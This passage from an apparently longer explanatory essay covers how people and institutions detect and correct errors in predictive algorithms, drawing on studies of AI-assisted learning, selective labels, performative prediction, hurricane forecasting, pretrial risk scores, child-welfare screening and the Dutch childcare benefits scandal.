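These experiments tested people soon after they had used AI. They show that people can finish a task with AI but learn less from doing it. They don't show that experts forget what they already knew, or how large the gap in learning would be after a year. The engineers and students also used versions of GPT-4, not today's assistants.

### What people say about their own thinking

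Surveys are a different kind of evidence from experiments, although news reports often present the two together. In 2025 Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers to describe 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who had more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey recorded how much effort people remembered making, but didn't test them without the AI. Someone who puts less effort into a routine email may not have lost any skill.

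People are also poor judges of what they have learned. In the Turkish experiment, students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less. For the same reason, surveys in which people report gains from AI are weak evidence. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri and Houck (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills. They may well have, but the survey did not measure what they could do without AI.

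For *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bari, Islam and colleagues gave 22 people both a questionnaire and seven reasoning problems. Those who said that AI had reduced their patience tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.36). With so few people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in ten. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already find such problems hard may rely on AI more.

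### Why Go players got better

Professional Go players improved after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so using a superior machine does not always weaken people. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that no one had made before in the same position, and these new moves were more often good. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues examined 749,190 moves from the years around the release of a strong public program. They found that players made fewer and smaller mistakes after the release, and that the gains were largest early in the game and among younger players.

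This partly answers Kissinger, who left open whether people could learn the machine's moves. But both studies compare earlier games with later ones, as the Polish researchers did with colonoscopies, so they deserve some of the same caution. A sudden rise after decades of little change is harder to attribute to coincidence than a difference between two three-month periods. Still, some of the improvement may come from memory, since players can learn opening moves by heart, and a move copied from a program counts as new if no professional had played it before.

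The players used the programs very differently from the way a doctor uses a box on a screen. They studied the machine's moves between games and tried to work out why those moves were good. Then they played tournament games against other people without a program, which gave them a reason to learn and soon showed them whether they had understood.

In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests where nothing stops people from using AI, and linked them to the entrants of two international competitions that supervise people in person and forbid AI. Two programmers may submit equally good work on the website although only one could have written it alone. Yao's results fit the idea that programmers who add AI to their practice get into the supervised competitions, while those who use it instead of practising don't.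 The study is observational, so it can't rule out that the successful programmers would have done well anyway.

### When a lost skill matters

Many people who own calculators have become slow at long division, and it has done them little harm. A calculator is almost never wrong, its task doesn't change from year to year, and anyone who doubts an answer can check it on another calculator. A nurse still needs a rough sense of how large a dose should be, to notice when someone has typed one ten times too large, but she doesn't need to be able to work out the exact dose in her head.

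A predictive system makes mistakes even when everyone types in the right facts, and it can get worse as patients or defendants change. Here a person's skill helps to find the errors. Return to the machine that is right 90% of the time and the reviewer who checks its disagreements with a person. If the person's errors are independent of the machine's, her accuracy affects the review of 100 cases as follows:

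| Person's accuracy | Disagreements to review | Machine errors among them | Share of reviewed cases that are machine errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26 | 8 | 31% |
| 70% | 34 | 7 | 21% |
| 60% | 42 | 6 | 14% |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 10% |

As she loses skill, she disagrees with the machine more often, so the reviewer has more cases to look at but finds fewer errors. At 50% accuracy she is guessing, and the reviewer would do just as well picking cases at random. She might still look like a safeguard because she disagrees more often.

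Losing this skill matters more when there are few other ways to discover the system's errors. A hospital that soon learns what happened to its patients and tracks the results can notice a failing model even if its doctors have lost some of their skill. Where outcomes take years to appear, or never do, skilled people may be the only check. An institution also needs some skilled people to take over when the software stops working and to notice when it has been predicting the wrong thing.

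The disputed detection rate at the Polish centres could be measured only because the centres turned the software off on some days as part of their trial. A hospital could do the same to give its doctors practice and check whether they were getting worse. But at the rates in the pooled trials, doctors who examined one patient in ten without the software would find adenomas in about 8 fewer people out of every 1,000 patients, and most of the adenomas they missed would be small.

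## Do predictive systems show their own errors?

An institution whose staff can no longer catch a predictive system's mistakes has to find them in its records, but the records often look the same whether the system was right or wrong. One reason is that an organisation never observes the outcome for the people it turned away, a problem known as selective labels. Another is performative prediction, in which acting on a forecast can change the outcome, sometimes enough to make a mistaken forecast come true.

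### What a lender never finds out

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering selective labels as a graduate student, when he advised a company that made very small loans and was exploring whether a model could improve its lending decisions. When the model disagreed with a loan officer's decision, D'Amour could check whether the applicant repaid only if the officer had approved the loan. If the officer had refused someone the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check because no loan had been made.

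Outcome data can be missing for a large share of the people a model scores. According to *Hidden Tails* (2026), the American online lender LendingClub issued 53,367 loans in 2012, of which 8,644 ended in default, and rejected 337,277 applications. It made no loans to applicants with credit scores below 660, who accounted for 46% of applications. A model trained on the 2012 loans will still produce a forecast for someone with a score of 600, but none of those loans could show that the forecast was wrong.

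A lender's accounts eventually show its bad loans but not its wrongful refusals. D'Amour points out that wrongful refusals mostly hurt the applicant, whereas bad loans mostly hurt the lender. The lender therefore has less reason to look for wrongful refusals.

Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a lender that retrains its model only on the people it accepted can end up as far as possible from the model it would have chosen with full information. In their simplest example, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten are of one type and the rest are of another, and the model can rate one type higher only by rating the other lower. If the lender starts by slightly favouring the rarer type and lends only to them, they all repay, and retraining on those loans leads it to favour them as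 strongly as the model allows. With data on everyone, it would have treated the two types alike and lent to both.

### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

Unlike in that example, people's behaviour often depends on the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it thinks they are likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

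In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the debate to this argument. In 1954 Herbert Simon and others proved that some forecasts can remain correct on average even after people have reacted. Perdomo shows that a learning algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently. However, a forecast that is correct on average can still be a bad one to act on.

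Suppose that 10% of a group of borrowers would default at an interest rate of 8%, and 30% at a rate of 25%. The bank charges 25% if it forecasts 30% defaults, and 8% if it forecasts 10%:

| Forecast | Interest rate | Borrowers who default | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 10% | 8% | 10% | 0.09 |

Both forecasts come true. The lower one has a smaller error and leaves far fewer people in default, but a bank that starts with the higher one won't discover this from its own data.

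Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no alternative would have predicted better on the data that result from using the model itself. In symbols, a stable model θ* satisfies

θ* = the θ that minimises E[loss(Z; θ)], where Z ~ D(θ*)

Here θ stands for a model's settings, Z for a case and its outcome, and D(θ*) for the cases and outcomes that occur when people act on the predictions of a model with settings θ*. The loss measures the model's error, and E means the average. The formula tests every alternative θ on data produced under θ*. A performatively optimal model has the smallest average error when each model is tested on the outcomes that its own use would produce.

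The bank's 30% forecast is stable. Suppose an analyst proposes changing it to 10% and tests the idea on last year's borrowers, who all paid 25% interest. The Brier score of the new forecast would be

0.3 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.25

which is worse than 0.21, so the analyst drops the proposal. Retraining also returns 30%, this year and every year after. The bank would have to charge some people 8% to discover that the lower forecast would have come true as well. A later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), makes the general point that existing data usually tell us nothing about how any other model would perform once people acted on it.

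The theory doesn't show how often this happens. Perdomo and colleagues prove that under fairly strong conditions, including that outcomes respond only mildly to changes in the model, retraining settles on a stable model close to the optimal one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of continuously learning algorithms will reach stability, so a system may well become stable without anyone intending it. The most worrying result is in Perdomo's 2025 paper, which proves that a forecaster can pass every statistical comparison between forecasts and outcomes and still have the largest error of all the models under consideration, when each is judged on the outcomes it would cause.

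Even a model that is optimal in this sense may be a terrible policy. A bank that charged borrowers so much that they all defaulted, and predicted exactly that, would have a perfect Brier score. Perdomo notes that developers can choose a loss measure that counts bad outcomes as well as bad forecasts, but this has to be a deliberate choice.

### Lending to fifty people at random

A lender can expose both kinds of hidden error by making some exceptions to its rule. Suppose its model predicts that 30% of the applicants it refuses would default, but the true rate is 10%. The lender earns $150 on each repaid loan and loses $600 on each default, so it makes money only if fewer than 20% default, and the forecast makes refusing these applicants seem sensible.

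The lender now picks 50 of them at random and gives them loans. It should see about 15 defaults if the model is right and about 5 if the true rate is 10%. If each borrower independently had a 30% chance of defaulting, the probability of five or fewer defaults would be

P(5 or fewer) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁵⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 0 to 5 ≈ 0.0007

or less than 1 in 1,000. The lender doesn't need such an extreme result to doubt the model. Nine or fewer defaults would occur about 4% of the time at a true rate of 30%, and about 98% of the time at a true rate of 10%.

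The lender can expect to lose $3,750 on the 50 loans if the model is right, but if the model is wrong, the lender can expect to gain $3,750, plus $75 for every similar applicant it accepts afterwards. The lender has to choose the 50 applicants at random, because if loan officers picked those who seemed safest, a low default rate would reveal little about the others.

Now suppose that being refused a loan makes people more likely to default. The same people default 10% of the time if they get this loan, but those who are refused turn to more expensive lenders, and 30% of them default there. If the lender looked up what happened to the people it refused, it would find a default rate of 30%, just as the model predicted. Véliz's claim that self-fulfilling prophecies produce no error signals fits this lender until it makes the 50 random loans. About 5 of those borrowers, or 10%, would default,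 compared with 30% of the people it refused. Because chance decided who got a loan, the refusals are the likely cause of the difference.

### Why hurricane forecasts are easier to correct

Weather forecasters largely avoid these problems. A forecast doesn't change a hurricane's path, and everyone can see where the storm went. Forecasters can therefore score any number of models against the same storm, whereas two lending models would have led to different loans and different defaults.

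As Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models first predicted it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's AI model predicted it would head towards the western Florida Panhandle. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle.

Forecasters measure accuracy throughout the season, which gives stronger evidence than one storm. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports that as of 6 September, DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths more accurately than any other public model. Its five-day forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center. Over a longer period, according to the AFP report eNCA's *AI sharpens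 hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

The same scoring exposes bad models. Forecasters compare each model with a "no-skill" benchmark, which Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes as climatology and persistence, or roughly what storms usually do and what the current storm has been doing. In 2025 the AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storms' paths well but was worse than climatology at predicting their strength, which its developers knew it greatly underestimated. In August 2026 they introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. The correction doesn't yet cover the sets of forecasts that professionals mostly rely on, but people found a serious fault in a learned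 model and partly repaired it within about a year.

As in the forecasting contests, people can correct a forecast by scoring it, but only in the respects they score. DeepMind's model had the smallest average error for the path of Hurricane Lowell, which brushed past Hawaii in September, but its forecasts jumped around between runs. The National Hurricane Center shifted its forecast more steadily, and James Franklin, a former branch chief there who compiled the scores, thought the center had settled on the right path sooner. Average errors don't show how useful that steadiness is. The center accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts consistent, because officials have to decide whether to evacuate people.

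Performative effects can also return when forecasters predict harm to people, for example if officials forecast many deaths and everyone leaves.

### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can't reveal a badly chosen label, even when every outcome is recorded. This was the problem with the software that ranked patients by healthcare costs. Re-arrest is another doubtful label, because police arrest members of some groups more often for offences that all groups commit at similar rates, as Coston, Kawakami and colleagues point out in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022). A model that predicts re-arrest accurately may therefore predict crime poorly.

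Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test for one version of this mistake. Discriminant validity is a term from psychology. A questionnaire about depression has it if the answers don't simply measure something else, such as anxiety. Coston wants to know whether an algorithm predicts an acceptable outcome, such as success in law school, better than one it has no business predicting, such as race. An algorithm passes if there is good statistical evidence that

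average error on the unacceptable outcome > average error on each acceptable outcome

The analyst first uses a set of cases reserved for this step to convert the algorithm's score into a separate probability forecast for each outcome. Without this step, an algorithm could seem unable to predict race only because its scores were on the wrong scale. The analyst then calculates the forecast errors for each person in a new set of cases and checks whether the errors on the unacceptable outcome are larger by more than chance would explain.

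Coston borrows the logic from Popper and from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who argues that a claim gains support by passing a test it would probably have failed if it were false. Coston's test assumes at the start that the algorithm is at fault, so passing is evidence in the algorithm's favour, but failing is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

For her first case, Coston built a model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race. The following figures show how well it ranked people on each outcome, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

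| Outcome | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 |
| Overall grades | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
| Being white | 0.89 |
| Gender | 0.50 |

Race was the outcome with the smallest error for 91% of the students, but 93% of the students in the data were white, so guessing "white" every time would usually be right. The test may therefore fail algorithms too easily when almost everyone belongs to one group. But ranking accuracy doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, and the model was much better at separating white from non-white students than at the task Coston had trained it for. A version built to hide race from the model's predictions also failed the test.

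Coston's second case was the COMPAS reoffending score. She used re-arrest within two years as the acceptable outcome, although she considers it a poor measure of crime. The audit did not show that COMPAS predicted re-arrest better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25 or Black. The failure was clear for age but narrow for race, where the p-value was 0.0255, above the 0.025 cutoff. The ranking accuracies were 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. These results cast doubt on whether the score contains much beyond a defendant's age, but they don't settle the matter. The data cover only defendants who were free to reoffend, so selective labels limit the audit as well as the tool.

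An analyst can run this test only after suspecting what the algorithm might really be predicting. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, looked for welfare fraud with a model trained to predict any inaccuracy in a claim, including honest mistakes. Testing that model against race or age would not have revealed the problem unless honest mistakes also varied by race or age, so someone had to think about how people fill in forms.

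TU Delft's *The political dimension of algorithmic error* (2023) raises a further worry, that machine learning specialists treat every error as a means of improving the algorithm, so finding errors seldom leads anyone to question using an algorithm at all. Coston's advice partly addresses this concern. If an algorithm keeps failing even with plenty of data, she wants its developers to reconsider the task itself, including whether it is suitable for prediction.

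### A sepsis model that hospitals could have checked

Sometimes evidence of a system's errors is available but nobody examines it. Hospitals usually find out which patients developed sepsis, so they could have checked the alerts from Epic's tool against those cases. Yet Sánchez notes that routine use didn't reveal the tool's low ranking accuracy (0.63), which outside researchers later measured. Liu and colleagues add that the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. At those rates, if 7 in every 100 patients had sepsis, staff would have received alerts for 18 patients, only about 2 of whom had it.

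According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scores in later outside evaluations of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on another hospital's result, whether good or bad.

In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reports accuracy between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a large improvement, but the model still produces many false alerts and performs much better at some institutions than at others, so the study recommends that hospitals test it locally.

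The result of even a local test can depend on which definition of sepsis the hospital uses as the label. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* examines this question. Treatment can also distort the model's measured accuracy. If an alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the hospital may count the alert as a false alarm.

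### The cost of finding out

Outside validation is the cheapest remedy and raises few ethical problems, because it mostly uses existing records. But those records don't show whether people who never got a loan would have repaid one, and a model that accurately predicts the wrong label will still pass.

Random exceptions can supply some of the missing outcomes, but they may harm borrowers. If the lender's model is right, 15 of the 50 borrowers will default and may end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. The lender could promise not to pursue their debts, but borrowers who knew this would have less reason to repay, which would spoil the test. Smaller loans would limit the damage, though people may repay them more reliably than large ones. Experiments in lending are feasible. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) describes one in which a pawn lender offered different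 contracts on different days and researchers measured the effect on default. But that lender changed only the terms of its loans, and lending to people whom a model has marked as likely to default is a bigger step.

Exceptions are much harder to justify when other people bear the risk. A court could randomly release some defendants it would otherwise jail, but if one of them committed a crime, the victim would have had no say in the experiment. Courts would at least not need to jail anyone at random, because they already see what released defendants do.

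Exceptions also reveal less when the feared outcome is rare. Suppose a score implies that 3% of a group of defendants would commit a violent offence if released, when the true figure is 1%. If a court released 50 of them and none offended, this would be weak evidence against the score, because it would happen 22% of the time even if the score were right (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). The court would have to release many hundreds of people to distinguish the two rates reliably, so the most serious forecasts would need the largest and most dangerous experiments to test them.

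Researchers can partly make up for the missing outcomes by comparing lenient officials with strict ones, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did with hospital shifts, but this shows nothing about people whom every official would refuse. Valdrighi and colleagues propose setting upper and lower limits on how likely refused applicants are to repay, then training the model against the worst case within them. In simulated lending, the results came close to those from training on everyone's outcomes. However, the method offers much weaker protection if all anyone knows is that the probability lies between 0 and 1. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a judge may also have decided partly on facts missing from the data, so the people she released may differ from those she jailed even when their records look identical.

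In some settings nobody would accept random exceptions. If doctors withdraw treatment from a neurological patient because they expect no recovery, they will never learn whether the patient might have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to such patients, but keeps these uncertain cases separate from those with known outcomes. This is sensible because the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to stop treatment.

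A trial of the whole policy often gives better evidence at less risk. D'Amour explains a method by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues in which chance decides whether officials see the model's advice, while the officials still make every decision. Suppose that 1,000 loan applicants go to officers without advice and another 1,000 to officers with it:

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Loans approved | 600 | 700 |
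| Borrowers who repaid | 540 | 635 |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 60 | 65 |

Nobody knows how many applicants in each group would have repaid if everyone had received a loan, but because the groups were formed at random, the number should be about the same in both. If that number is R, officers without advice refused R − 540 applicants who would have repaid, and officers with advice refused R − 635. The difference is 95 whatever R is, so the advice prevented about 95 wrongful refusals and led to about 5 more defaults. The lender can work this out without making any loans that its officers opposed.

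The method assumes that a borrower's repayment depends only on whether he gets a loan, not on who made the decision or who else got one. It also can't show exactly how the model would perform alone. If the model would have approved 100 people whom the officers refused, anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted.

Trials can also reveal failures unrelated to accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so even perfect recommendations would have changed little.

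All these checks take time, and people can be harmed while an agency waits. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) presents a mathematical model of an agency that observes people before deciding whom to help. Each person's forecast improves as the agency collects more observations. But the people at highest risk, who are the easiest to identify, tend to be evicted or drop out of school first. Those who remain are more alike, so the agency can become worse at ranking them even as its individual forecasts improve. When risks are very unequal or the budget is large, the agency does more good by acting early on rough forecasts. It could still assign some help at random from the start, to test the forecasts while it can act on the results.

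## Can officials and the people affected correct a prediction?

Officials who see a score are the first people who could act on evidence that it is wrong. Laboratory experiments show that people often accept wrong advice, but judges and social workers have information, duties and worries that the volunteers lack, so it helps to look at what officials do in their own jobs.

### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

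When Dane County, Wisconsin, introduced the Public Safety Assessment in 2017, it agreed to test whether the scores did any good. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout showed the scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation from the county's own table, which matched scores to conditions of release. A clerk gave out the case numbers in order and prosecutors couldn't influence them, so the choice of which cases came with a printout was effectively random.

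The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, which releases a defendant on a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge chose a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without the printout and 705 of the 948 with it. About 29% of defendants missed court in the cases without the printout and 30% in the cases with it.

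These totals hide some changes in who got which decision. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, could compare the judge's decisions with the recommendations in both groups, because staff had calculated a recommendation even when the judge didn't see it:

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|---|
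| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

When the recommendation was cash bail, the judge set cash bail in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. When it was a signature bond, the judge set cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing it and in 11% after seeing it. Seeing either recommendation therefore made the judge more likely to follow it. Even so, the judge departed from it in about a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient.

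To find out whether these overrides were wise, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake: cash bail for someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond, and a signature bond for someone who then committed a crime. They found that seeing the printouts did not significantly change the judge's error rate. They also estimated that following every recommendation automatically would have led to substantially more needless cash bail, so the judge's independence protected some defendants from recommendations that were too harsh.

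Someone who cares much more about preventing crime than about avoiding needless bail might still want to follow the recommendations. The researchers therefore varied the relative weight of the two mistakes. The data clearly favoured the judge if a needless cash bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive, and they didn't favour following the recommendations automatically at any ratio the researchers tried. The researchers present these results as an illustration of their method because they had data from only part of the trial.

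*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, which show that the scores affected decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 58% got a signature bond when the scores were unavailable and 45% when they were available. But new crime, missed hearings, days in jail before trial and racial fairness did not change significantly.

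Griffin and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. The scores may have done a poor job of separating risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, since people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would miss a hearing or commit a crime on a signature bond but not on cash bail or something similar. The judge's choice made no difference to how the other 95% behaved, so neither an accurate score nor a wise override could have changed the outcome.

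The county at least knows this about its tool, because it withheld the scores in half its cases. Most places that use such tools give judges the recommendations only as advice. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, judges frequently ignore them, so the tools have done little to reduce cash bail or detention.

### Good and bad overrides

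In Dane County, the judge seems to have done better than the recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that most judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse than the recommendations. The city was one of the first places in the United States to introduce a pretrial risk score.

The three economists compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Suppose a judge releases 80 out of 100 people, and 16 of them miss court or get arrested again. If only 14 of the 80 people with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge's overrides have raised the misconduct rate from 17.5% to 20%. Because the number of releases is the same, the comparison doesn't penalise a judge for being lenient. Nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved, so the economists estimated this from other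 judges' results, which they could do because the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges could have done at least as well by choosing at random.

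The better and weaker judges overrode the score about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups had similar political affiliations and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also fit Meehl's worry that people see exceptions where there are none. They became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial.

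The two findings conflict less than they seem to because the studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues tested how well judges ranked defendants, with the number of releases held constant. The Wisconsin researchers tested complete recommendations, including the thresholds in the county's table. With those thresholds, the table recommended cash bail in 36% of the cases without a printout, while the judge set it in 25%. A judge can rank defendants worse than a score does and still be right that the threshold is too strict. Griffin and colleagues also doubt that the scores ranked defendants well in Dane County.

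Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides suits every judge. A court that forbade overrides would lose the good ones its best judges make, while a court that allowed them freely would keep many bad overrides. Courts could instead tell judges how their overrides turned out, or teach them to look for the facts that the best judges use. It is not yet known whether such training works.

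Judges also have reasons unrelated to accuracy to follow or reject a recommendation. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that this happened even though the predictions had not changed. One plausible reason is that a judge who releases someone on a tool's recommendation expects less blame if the person commits a crime.

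Fear of blame can also push judges the other way, towards following the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often did not improve the judges' decisions.

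### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

A fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how experienced staff respond to wrong scores. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate each report of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely the hotline is to receive another report about the child. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains how these estimates reached the workers.

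The tool turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score in the family. If two children score 6 and 12 for removal and 8 and 15 for another report, the worker sees 15. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

For some time after the launch, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts about families. The tool therefore displayed incorrect scores, which sometimes put a case on the wrong side of the threshold for mandatory investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores, compared them with the workers' decisions, and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

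This result is more encouraging than most of the laboratory findings on automation bias, perhaps largely because the workers had evidence besides the score. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves, including facts that the tool had mistakenly treated as absent. Someone who has only the score can't detect errors this way.

The study's test was also fairly easy. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have displayed, so the comparison doesn't show how well workers noticed when a correctly calculated score was a bad forecast for a particular child. Most of the faulty scores were close to the right ones, so following them often did little harm. Officials may also resist errors in one direction but not the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts in which human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing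 recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but they were more likely to follow mistakenly light ones for violent offences.

Overriding a score in Allegheny County corrected one family's case but didn't fix the database query, so the next family with the same missing records also got a faulty score. To fix the underlying fault, an agency has to collect its workers' overrides and look for patterns in them. It also helps if the agency admits the faults it finds, as Allegheny County did. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that such faults are common but that organisations seldom disclose them.

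### The Dutch childcare benefits case

People affected by a prediction usually can't see the score, let alone override it. The Dutch childcare benefits affair is the worst European example of what can follow, though official inquiries attribute it to much more than a predictive model.

The Dutch government pays parents an allowance in advance and checks it later. From 2013 the tax authority's benefits office used a model trained on past applications to score new ones by how likely they were to contain mistakes. Officials then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as an indicator of risk, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. A parent without Dutch nationality could therefore face a check when a Dutch parent in the same position would not.

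The model helped choose which parents officials checked, but a rule determined how much a parent had to repay. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a Dutch parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, describes an "all-or-nothing" approach. If childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered €9,000, and a mother could prove she had paid only €900 of her €1,000 share, the office could demand the whole €9,000 back. Officials also labelled many parents deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, and then denied them an ordinary repayment plan. The committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts.

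Some of the best-known cases began with officials' suspicions, not with the model. In 2014 Dutch officials who suspected a childminding agency of fraud stopped the allowances of parents who used it. The National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families and concluded in 2017 that it had been disproportionately harsh.

Even a model that identified incorrect applications perfectly would have sent the mother in the example to an official who demanded €9,000 over a missing €100. Under a proportionate rule, a wrongly selected parent would have faced an unfair check but not ruin. The model's discrimination was a serious wrong in itself and affected which families were subjected to the rule, but it doesn't explain why the rule was so destructive.

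Correction took years, and most of the pressure came from outside the benefits office. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, began challenging the decisions in 2014. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, wrote in March 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate families, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, repeatedly demanded information, while journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws continued to publish their findings. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but many parents waited years more for compensation.

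Parents could appeal all along, but the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Parents can use an appeal to show that an official misapplied a rule, but appealing does little for them when the official applied a bad rule correctly and the judges uphold it.

### What European law offers

Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. In the European Union, its main legal basis is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. *Conceptualising Contestability*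 (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) explains that when a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

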